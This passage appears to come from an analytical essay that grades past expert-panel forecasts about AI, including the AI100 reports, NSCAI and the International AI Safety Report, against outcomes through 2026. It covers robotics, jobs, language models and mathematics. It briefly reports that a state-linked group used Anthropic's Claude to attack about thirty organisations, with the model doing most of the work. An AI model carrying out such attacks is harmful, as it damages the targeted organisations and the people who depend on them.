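The panel was more careful about other robots. It predicted that special-purpose machines would deliver packages, clean offices and improve security, but that the cost of reliable hardware would limit them to narrow uses. The 2021 panel saw great advances in delivery robots and logistics. By 2025, drones from Wing and Zipline were delivering Walmart orders in the Dallas area, and Starship's small wheeled robots were bringing food to students on American university campuses. These services cover limited areas, and customers usually have to go outside to collect their orders, whereas the 2016 panel had also imagined robots that could climb the stairs to the front door. A stricter grader would leave this claim open until a typical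 city has such deliveries.

The panel noted that home robots had a disappointing record. People had bought 16 million Roomba vacuum cleaners, but the many other uses that early enthusiasts expected had not appeared. The 2021 panel said this had not changed. The 2016 panel's caution may have come from Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba and knew how hard such products were to build. Including an insider evidently did not guarantee caution, though, since the panel was less cautious about self-driving cars despite including Astro Teller, the head of X, the laboratory that was then developing Google's cars.

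The panel gave one unusually specific date, writing that research on cheap, safe robot arms would be applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025". In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in their training data. That is a close match, although "applicable" is easy to satisfy and these were research demonstrations rather than products.

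### Medicine, schools and policing

The healthcare chapter explains why computers had made less progress with medical scans than with ordinary photographs. Radiologists can already recognise a liver, so a useful system must judge whether a slightly darker smudge in it could be cancer, which is harder and strictly regulated. The panel therefore expected that over the next fifteen years AI would help to sort images by urgency and provide second checks, but would probably not fully automate radiology. That was a good forecast. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which published its first results in 2023, AI support reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found.

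Most of the panel's statements about clinical decision support, software that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, cannot be scored. The panel described a future in which a doctor would supervise a machine that matches symptoms to diseases. But, as with its broader claim about improving health, it attached conditions, including sufficient data and no regulatory, legal or social barriers.

The panel was right that AI would spread in education but wrong about how. It expected growth in intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs built for one subject that give students hints when they get stuck on a problem. It thought schools had been slow to adopt them because they lacked money and evidence that the programs worked. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students began using a general chatbot for help in every subject, often without waiting for their schools to buy anything.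 The 2021 panel's comments are little help in judging this prediction because they deal mainly with teaching people about AI.

For public safety, the panel expected cities to rely heavily by 2030 on surveillance cameras, drones and predictive policing, which uses past data to estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Police use of cameras and drones has grown. But in 2020 the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a leading predictive program, and Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to adopt such software, banned predictive policing. If these trends continue until 2030, the forecast will be right about cameras and drones but wrong about predictive policing.

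The panel warned that predictive policing could target innocent people, but added that well-deployed tools might reduce human bias. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) noted that the first panel often balanced a possible harm with an abstract description of a better future, to be reached "through careful deployment". It also said that many of these harms were no longer hypothetical by 2021. A claim-by-claim score misses that the panel, though it named the right dangers, gave readers little reason to expect them soon.

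### Jobs

The 2016 panel wrote that AI would probably replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term, and would also create new kinds of jobs. The 2021 panel agreed that AI had not caused large economic effects, and noted that employment had been quite high just before the COVID-19 pandemic. It called the first panel's concerns about widespread labour market disruption premature but still worthy of attention.

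The verdict of "premature" seems a little unfair. The first panel had called it highly unlikely that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation, and had expected employment to change gradually. Its most serious warning, that most people's labour might eventually be worth too little to live on, was about the long term and had no date, so five quiet years do not refute it. The 2021 panel was also writing before chatbots reached most offices. "Premature" better fits the first panel's claim that AI was "poised to replace people" who drive taxis and trucks, since almost all of those vehicles still had human drivers in 2021.

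### Language technology

The chapter on research trends has one paragraph on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The panel treated it as a form of machine perception. It noted that 20% of Google's mobile searches were spoken and that researchers were moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue, "not just react to stylized requests". It also thought real-time translation between people was near. The 2021 panel listed real-time speech translation among the problems where the field had made remarkable progress.

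The first panel foresaw the direction of change but not its scale. It did not anticipate that one system would be able to do many different language tasks. It wrote repeatedly that each AI application required years of focused research and its own careful construction. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but the panel also based its forecasts on it. It imagined AI tutors, doctors' assistants and companion robots as separate projects that would each progress at their own pace.

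In June 2017, nine months after the report, eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks. Most earlier networks for text read one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they were slow to train and tended to lose details from early in a passage. A transformer compares every word in a passage with the others and learns how much each should influence the rest. Computers can make these comparisons in parallel, which allowed developers to train much larger networks on much more text.

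OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, is a transformer with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection taken mostly from the web. The researchers then gave it tasks in ordinary writing, often with a few worked examples, without retraining it for each one. GPT-3 could translate, answer factual questions and write short articles. It solved all the two-digit additions in one test and about 80% of the three-digit ones, although nobody had built it to do arithmetic. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every application needs its own years of research.

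The 2016 panel wrote that deep learning was making "significant inroads" into language. The 2021 panel said these inroads had become some of the most dramatic advances in AI. Human-like dialogue, which the first panel had discussed under entertainment, arrived well before 2030. Google's Gemini app had a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

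Some of the evidence was already available in 2016. Researchers had published an early version of the transformer's comparison method in 2014, as an aid to translation, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks the month the panel's report came out. But better translation was still far from a system like GPT-3, and the panel should not take all the blame if the rest of the field also failed to anticipate one. A later section compares the panel's forecasts with those of researchers who answered a large survey in 2016.

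The panel's general statement about progress is harder to grade. The panel expected advances to come gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", but added that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally lead to game-changing applications. This arguably describes GPT-3 rather well, since OpenAI took a known design and used far more computing power and data. The prediction of gradual progress still counts as too slow here because the transformer was a new technique that took over language research within about three years. The panel also said that gradual progress would make it easier for society to adapt.

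The panel expected older forms of AI, such as logic and planning, to return as researchers realised the "inevitable limitations" of relying purely on deep learning. In 2021 deep learning was still the main source of visible progress. By 2026 developers were combining language models with search programs and proof checkers, so the forecast might be leniently scored as late rather than wrong. But neural networks remained at the centre of these systems.

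The 2016 panel's passage on computer vision covers recognising and captioning images but omits creating them. By 2021 AI could produce realistic pictures of people who did not exist, and the second panel reported a backlash against this use. The first panel could have raised the possibility, because in 2014 researchers had published the method behind many of these pictures, generative adversarial networks.

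### How independent was the 2021 review?

The 2021 comments came from people with close ties to the first panel. Julie Shah, a member of both panels, led the work. The standing committee that oversaw the second panel included two members of the first, its chair Peter Stone and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

Even so, the second panel wrote that several passages in the first report could be read as "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology alone will solve social problems. It also objected to the idea that developers could build a system first and win the public's trust afterwards.

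Other comments are more lenient than the facts justify. The 2021 panel gave Brooks's later date beside the claim that autonomous transportation would soon be commonplace, but did not judge the claim. Elsewhere it wrote that self-driving cars had not lived up to "the expectations of some", without mentioning that the first panel had shared those expectations, and it credited that panel with foreshadowing the difficulties. It recorded the advances in language technology but did not say that the first panel had underestimated them. As Littman and colleagues explain, the aim was to mark places where comparing the two reports was illuminating, so nobody listed all the claims and counted the errors.

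The beliefs the two panels shared may be a bigger problem than the members they shared. The 2021 panel also expected older forms of AI to make a comeback, so it did not treat the first panel's forecast as a mistake. A review by entirely new people from the same field could easily have done the same. In a better test, outsiders would choose which claims to score before anyone checked the outcomes.

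### The threat from AI and the White House report

The 2016 panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. This was correct for the following five years. The panel also thought it unlikely that AI systems would soon choose on their own to harm people, but accepted that people could use them to do harm.

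That forecast covered only the near future, however, and is no longer a reliable guide in 2026. AI agents now work for long periods on goals that people give them, though experts can reasonably disagree about how close this comes to what the panel meant. The panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The last part is a much stronger claim with no time limit, and the panel gave no argument for it.

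In October 2016 a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published its own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

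The White House forecast is easier to score than the AI100 panel's, because "at least decades" means at least twenty years. It would be wrong if general AI arrived before about 2036, and it can't be confirmed until then. The committee also cited a survey in which half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. People who give even odds by 2040 usually also give a substantial chance of an earlier date. An official who read only the consensus statement would not have known that many experts thought it could be wrong.

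## The 2021 AI100 report, scored

The second AI100 panel, chaired by Brown University computer scientist Michael Littman, published its report in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hopes for AI had cooled by then. Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021) recalled the high expectations of five years earlier and noted that self-driving cars were still in testing and a well-known maker of pizza robots had switched to food packaging. When Brown University (2021) announced the report, it stressed that success in language and image processing had made it more urgent to deal with harms such as discrimination and deliberate deception.

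The first panel looked ahead to 2030, but the second wrote mostly about 2021, so its forecasts are scattered among descriptions of the present. The table below scores fifteen of its claims. Undated claims have a deadline of the end of 2026. A warning counts as borne out if the harm has since occurred on a significant scale.

| What the panel wrote | When | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
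| AI stays very far from human abilities unless tied more closely to the physical world | No date, "likely" | Too slow |
| Independent mathematical discovery is an open challenge | 2021 | Unscorable as a forecast |
| The pendulum swings back toward explicitly designed systems | "May be starting" | Too optimistic on timing |
| Combining neural networks with symbolic AI may bring the most progress | Next decade | Open |
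| The largest training runs cannot keep growing at the pace of the 2010s | No date | Borne out |
| Summarising and chat programs have great potential | No date | Borne out |
| AI takes over many mundane and dangerous tasks | "Near future" | Borne out, mainly for office work |
| AI automates much more of chemistry and biology | No date | Borne out |
| Radiologists remain in charge of cancer diagnoses | No date | Borne out |
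| Large-scale economic disruption takes many years, if it happens at all | "Likely" | Borne out so far |
| New technology does not reach every part of the economy at once | No date | Borne out |
| Criminals and propagandists use AI to deceive people | Present danger | Borne out |
| AI repeats and magnifies bias in its training data | Present danger | Borne out |
| AI makes it easier to spy and kill at scale | Present danger | Borne out |
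| People treat AI as a cure-all and trust it too much | Present danger | Borne out |

Eleven of the fifteen claims proved correct, better than the first panel's nine. But most of them were fairly safe. Few informed readers in 2021 would have denied that biased data produce biased decisions or that radiologists would keep their jobs for another five years. The two clear errors were both about how capable neural networks could become, the most important question in the report for a reader preparing for 2026.

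### Human abilities and the physical world

The panel expressed its doubts about general AI with three different degrees of confidence. In its answer on grand challenges, the panel said it was an open question whether a system could learn good models of cause and effect from text alone. The full version of AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* said that AI would "perhaps" never gain common sense or general intelligence without closer ties to the physical world. In the summary at the front of the report, the panel wrote "likely" instead of "perhaps" and extended the claim to human abilities in general. Most busy readers would have seen only this summary, which was the most confident version.

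The claim rests on a serious argument. People learn what causes what by acting on things and seeing what happens, but a program trained on text is given only examples of which words tend to follow which. It may learn that people carry umbrellas when it rains without learning that leaving the umbrella at home won't keep the rain away. The panel listed causality, intuitive physics and the ability to draw analogies as parts of common sense that AI still lacked.

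Developers later made language models far more capable without giving them bodies. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, learned from text and images. It scored 86% on a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3 and about 90% for experts, as estimated by the test's designers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. People used the same program to draft letters, write code, get medical information and study for exams.

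The summary's version of the claim was too slow, because "very far from human abilities" is no longer a fair description of systems that do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians. These systems still fall short in physical tasks. Robots that tidy unfamiliar kitchens were research demonstrations in 2025, while programs that write good essays had been on sale for years. Developers train newer models partly by letting them run code and see whether it works, which could be counted as interaction, but a computer that runs code is not the physical world in the panel's sense. The "perhaps never" version of the claim can't be scored.

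### Mathematical discovery

The panel took its list of open problems partly from a 1988 speech by the AI pioneer Raj Reddy. It judged that researchers had fully or largely solved Reddy's challenges of a champion chess machine, a translating telephone, a car that avoids accidents and a program that answers questions about a textbook. It considered mathematical discovery still open, along with a set of machine tools that could make other tools from local materials. The panel specified in a footnote that, to meet the mathematics challenge, a program would have to come up with a new and interesting conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand.

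This described the field in 2021 and was not a forecast. But the panel also listed a related challenge with a precise test. A program would have to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, under the same time limit as the contestants and with proofs that software could check within ten minutes.

Progress began almost at once. In December 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and several mathematicians reported that a neural network had found a pattern linking two ways of measuring knots. The mathematicians turned the pattern into a conjecture and proved a theorem from it, so people still did most of the reasoning. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.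 In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and reached the gold threshold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which the original challenge did not allow, but the start-up Harmonic published computer-checked solutions to five of the problems the same month.

In 2026 AI moved from contest problems to research problems in mathematics. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the disproof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson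 reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction entirely new.

By the standard in the panel's footnote, AI has clearly met the part about proofs. The part about conjectures is less clear, because the most famous results of 2026 settle questions that people had posed. But very few mathematicians ever settle a question of that importance, and it would be odd not to call the results discoveries. Readers of the 2021 report could not have guessed from it that this challenge would be met within about five years, while another on the same list, robot footballers beating the World Cup champions, would still be far off.

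### The swinging pendulum

The most contestable forecast in the report is in AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), on whether engineers should build human knowledge into AI systems or let general methods learn from data. The panel introduced the question through an exchange between Richard Sutton and Rodney Brooks, a member of the 2016 panel. Sutton had argued in 2019 that seventy years of research showed general methods winning by a large margin whenever more computing power became available. Brooks replied that every success had also taken a great deal of human ingenuity.

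The panel described AI research as a pendulum swinging between general methods and hand-coded expert systems. Researchers tried general problem-solving methods in the 1960s and 1970s, turned to expert systems in the 1980s, and returned to general methods with deep learning in the 2010s. The panel thought these methods were running into limits and that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end." In their notes on the first report, Littman and colleagues likewise wrote that the pendulum might be starting to swing back.

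Readers would have taken this claim as a forecast, because the panel gave six reasons for it and made it the main point of its answer. It is therefore scored here, although a strict grader would leave it unscored because it says "may". It gets the same label as the first panel's similar forecast, "too optimistic on timing", because both panels underrated deep learning and expected hand-designed methods to return sooner than they have.

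The six limits were computing power, model size, environmental cost, data, brittleness and a lack of meaning. On model size, the panel drew a wrong conclusion from a correct premise. OpenAI had calculated that the computation in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. That is roughly elevenfold growth each year, or about 145,000-fold over five years. The panel correctly called such growth unsupportable. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, Epoch AI, 2024) found a slower pace. But even fourfold or fivefold annual growth multiplies computation by about 1,000 to 3,000 in five years, which was enough for the field to advance from GPT-3 to systems that won Olympiad gold. The panel didn't consider how much progress slower growth would still allow.

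The environmental limit was weaker still, as the panel partly acknowledged. It cited a 2015 warning that computing and communications could use half of the world's electricity by 2030, but noted that companies had been making data centres more efficient faster than they expanded them, and that offsetting the carbon dioxide from training GPT-3 would cost only a few thousand dollars. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, though it expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

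The panel gave real examples of AI's brittleness and failure to grasp meaning, but they soon became outdated as evidence. It noted that Google Translate would translate "the keyboard is dead" and "the keyboard is alive" word by word, even though only the first makes sense as a metaphor. A current chatbot can explain the difference. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. Researchers still find inputs that make models fail in strange ways, and models still invent facts. Developers have mostly responded with more training rather than a return to hand-written rules.

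The panel suggested that neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to older methods based on logic and symbols, might bring the most progress over the next decade. It cited *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), a long argument for such hybrid systems by the psychologist Gary Marcus. The panel's example was Dr. Fill, a program that won an American crossword tournament in 2021 by combining deep learning, classical AI and special knowledge of crosswords. This forecast runs to 2031 and is still open. The systems that write proofs for a logical proof checker are arguably hybrids and count in its favour. In most of them, though, a general neural network does the creative work and the symbolic part only checks it, which is quite different from what Marcus had in mind.

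Experts were openly divided over deep learning at the time. Two months before the report appeared, The Next Web (2021) described an article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, discussed how to overcome its weaknesses. They did not believe in mixing neural networks with symbolic AI. The headline of *Mammoth AI report says era of deep learning may fade* (2021) added "but that's unlikely". On the other side, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) had reported that some leading researchers feared deep learning was drawing energy away from ideas AI might need to match even a child. The panel leaned toward this side, which has so far done worse.

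### What the panel knew about GPT-3

OpenAI had published GPT-3 several months before the panel began work, and the report mentions it often. In AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, the panel wrote that such models could produce news stories, poems and computer code that readers often couldn't tell from human work. It included pictures of a stained-glass blue strawberry from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as evidence that the program made new combinations instead of retrieving old pictures. (It also wrote that GPT-3 could process over a trillion words of data. OpenAI had trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

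The panel also knew about scaling. It noted that performance "appears to follow a power law" as models and data grow, and cited the main papers. In one of them, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict the next piece of text. They found that the prediction error L falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L ∝ N^(−0.076).

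A tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, as long as there is enough data. Similar rules held for data and computing power, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range, and the curves showed no sign of leveling off.

These laws helped the panel less than they seem to in hindsight. They predict a model's average error in guessing text, but not which tasks a model with a 16% lower error will be able to do. Nobody could have used them to predict that a larger model would pass a law exam. The panel also had good reasons for doubt. It wrote that models with superhuman scores on some question-answering tests exploited accidental patterns in those tests and did much worse on questions that people naturally ask. It concluded that a lack of deep understanding fundamentally limited their use in many sensitive applications. It also observed that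 GPT-3 often broke rules, conventions and common sense, especially in long passages or in conversation.

All this was true of GPT-3. But the conversational problem was much easier to reduce than one would expect from the word "fundamentally". Within six months of the report, OpenAI described asking people to rank a model's answers and then training the model to produce the kind they preferred. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT.

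Another paper the panel cited contained a stronger hint. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced the 57-subject test on which GPT-4 later scored 86%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about that, and the largest scored 44%. The versions shared a design, so the improvement came with size. The panel used the paper to support its view that Reddy's textbook challenge was partly solved, but it didn't discuss how a model ten or a hundred times larger might perform.

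Some of the panel's colleagues at Stanford did raise that kind of question. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, published in August 2021 by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors, argued that AI was shifting toward single large models that people adapt to many tasks. It devoted chapters to the possible effects on law, medicine, education and the economy. Percy Liang, who led the work, and Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author, both sat on the standing committee that oversaw the AI100 panel. The paper appeared too late to shape the panel's text, but people close to the panel were already discussing the idea.

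The panel came close to the same idea. It called transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, a promising tool for more general AI because they worked on text, images and even protein structures. But it gave as much attention to other approaches, including intrinsic motivation, which rewards a program for exploring new situations, and meta-learning, which trains it to pick up new tasks quickly. These methods had done well mainly in video games and similar settings, and they contributed much less than transformers to the general systems of the next five years.

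According to the biographies in the report, none of the 17 panel members worked mainly on training large language models. Several had spent their careers on reasoning, analogy, decision-making or robotics, the areas where GPT-3 was weakest. Given that background, the panel reasonably doubted that GPT-3 understood what it wrote and did not promise that larger models would. Its suggestion that deep learning's dominance might be ending was less reasonable, because the only quantitative evidence in the report suggested the opposite. A fairer report would have said that one system might soon do a wide range of office work if the trend continued, and that experts disagreed about whether it would.

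### Jobs and productivity

The panel's claims about economics were better supported. Its members included Guy Berger, an economist at LinkedIn, and it relied on official statistics. Productivity, the output an economy gets from its inputs, had grown unusually slowly in the 2010s, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that machines were replacing workers. Just before the pandemic, the share of Americans of prime working age with a job had reached its highest level since 2001. Companies worldwide had invested $68 billion in AI in 2020, compared with almost $4 trillion in total private investment in the United States alone.

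Other research at the time supported this reading. The economists Acemoglu and Autor and their co-authors studied online job advertisements in a paper that the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in November 2021. They found that workplaces suited to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs as they adopted it, but any effect on employment and wages across whole occupations and industries was too small to detect.

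The panel concluded from this that large-scale disruption "will likely take many years, if it happens at all." It cited electricity and the first wave of information technology, which took decades to show up in economic data. In one such delay, which economists call a J-curve, companies first spend time and money reorganising their work, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises.

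The evidence since then mostly supports the panel, with an important exception for young workers. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Martha Gimbel and colleagues, Yale Budget Lab, 2025) examined how quickly the mix of American occupations was changing and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, and the effect on their earnings and hours was close to zero.

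*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found an exception in records from the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring began at about the same time and could explain part of the fall, but the gap remained when the three economists tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same company. So far the fall is limited to one age group in some occupations, which is short of large-scale disruption and fits the panel's remark that new technology is unlikely to reach every part of the economy at once.

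Studies of individual workplaces find much larger productivity gains than national statistics do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, with the least experienced improving by about a third. But faster work on one task may not lead to more finished products. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

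American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s. How much of this is due to AI is unclear, since the improvement began before most companies used chatbots for more than experiments. AI's effect on investment is much clearer. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The panel had cited low investment as evidence that AI was still economically minor, but investment is no longer low. The panel's forecast about disruption has held up so far, but anyone relying on it in 2026 needs newer evidence.

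### The dangers it named

The panel deserves full credit for most of its warnings. Its first was about techno-solutionism, the faith in technical fixes that it had also noticed in the first report. One example was the rush to build AI systems for treating COVID-19 patients, which produced little fit for hospital use. The panel also worried that people would swing between ignoring AI and trusting it when it was wrong. Chatbots made such misplaced trust common. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

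The panel explained how discrimination can enter a system without anybody intending it. The health-services company Optum had sold an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers left out race but used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In another case, an audit found that a résumé-screening tool gave most weight to whether applicants were called Jared and had played lacrosse at school. Similar bias has since been found in language models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) changed only the names on résumés and found that three models favoured names associated with white people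 in 85% of tests.

The panel foresaw that criminals, hostile states and extremists would use AI to deceive people. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants were AI-made copies of colleagues. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. The panel's broader warning that AI could become a threat to democracy is harder to confirm. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or fakes in Britain's 2024 election and 11 in the French and European elections, and found no clear effect on the results.

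The report gives surveillance and weapons only one sentence in its answer on dangers, and says more about them in its discussion of government. Both concerns were justified. European legislators have since banned the indiscriminate collection of face pictures from the internet for recognition databases, and the ban took effect in February 2025. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target on their own after losing contact with the operator.

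The same answer briefly mentions the loss of control over AI systems but omits AI that breaks into computers or helps people make biological weapons. Omitting computer attacks is harder to excuse, because the Asilomar panel had warned about AI-assisted malware in 2009. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that Claude had done most of the work.

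### The National Security Commission's report

Another American panel, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had raised both dangers six months before AI100's report appeared. Congress created it in 2018 to advise on how AI would affect defence and competition with other countries. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Eric Horvitz, the founder of AI100. Their *Final Report* (2021) is more than 700 pages long.

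The commission named five threats: AI-assisted disinformation, the mass collection of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and the use of AI in biotechnology. All but the last had clearly materialised by 2026, though governments and AI companies now treat biological misuse as a major risk. The commission also warned that China could overtake the United States in AI by 2031. Chinese companies have since produced some of the best downloadable models, but American companies still had the strongest systems in late 2026.

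The AI100 panel cited the commission's report as an example of rhetoric about an AI "race". It argued that such rhetoric hides the human choices behind technology and makes alternatives, such as cooperation, harder to see. The panel was right that a race narrative can encourage the behaviour it describes. But governments did go on to compete over AI and the advanced chips needed to train it, as the commission had assumed they would. In 2022 Congress passed a law with about $39 billion in incentives for American chip factories, and the US government restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. The commission had recommended both kinds of measure, so its report may have helped to bring about the competition it expected.

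The two groups were asked different questions, which explains much of the contrast. AI100 asked its panel about AI in everyday life, and the panel looked closely at people whom existing systems had harmed. Congress asked the commission what an adversary might do, so the commission had to imagine more capable systems than those of 2021. The commission also had reason to exaggerate, because several members ran companies that stood to gain from the government spending it recommended. Its recommendations included raising non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026, which Congress never came close to providing. Neither group forecast a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users, although Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

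## Panel reports of 2024 to 2026

Expert panels published at least six large assessments of AI between May 2024 and November 2026. None is five years old yet, so most of their forecasts are unresolved. But some passages went out of date within months, and graders can already score those. This is also a good time to decide how to score the rest, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

### The International AI Safety Report

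In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced AI backed a scientific report on the subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominate its advisers. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. All three focus on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

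The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, often presents rival positions side by side, whereas an AI100 panel negotiates a single position. For example, the 2025 edition says some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserves attention. This is an improvement on a single negotiated sentence, but the writers did not count how many experts held each view, so readers can't tell which opinions are common and which are rare.

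The interim edition likewise reported that experts expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, a range so wide that no outcome could contradict it. It said that much of the disagreement was about scaling. Some experts thought that more computing power and data would keep producing large gains, while others thought that deep learning lacked something basic, such as causal reasoning or the ability to learn from few examples.

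The interim edition's projection for computing power is easier to check. It projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest models published in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). These estimates imply a tenfold increase in 19 months, and a further fourfold increase would reach the bottom of the projected range. The 2025 edition projected about a hundredfold increase by 2026 and 10,000-fold by 2030. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so the final assessment will depend on outside estimates.

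The January 2025 edition was partly out of date before it appeared. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and on 20 December OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. One of the tests was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples, then applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved about 5% of the puzzles, while o3 solved 76%, or 88% with about 172 times as much computing power. Bengio added a note to the report saying that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result out of reach. Nine days before publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download.

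Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. In the first, they attributed most of the year's gains to new training methods and to letting models work longer on each problem, rather than to larger models. They also reported that some developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons.

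The February 2026 edition described AI's abilities as "jagged". According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), the report found AI impressive at mathematics, science and coding but still prone to false statements and unable to carry out long projects alone. It estimated that coding agents could reliably do tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and that the length of these tasks had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

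This projection already looks too slow. By December 2026 the leading agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Part of the gap may be due to the measure, since the half-hour figure requires success in 80% of attempts, which is a stricter standard than "often". The projection also depends heavily on the growth rate. If task length starts at half an hour at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours after four years, or roughly seven working days. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

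The 2026 edition offers scenarios for the period to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy run short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also separates a complete stall from a slowdown. The scenarios help officials test whether a policy would still work in each case. They are weak forecasts because they cover nearly everything that could happen, with no estimate of how likely each one is.

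### The AAAI panel's poll

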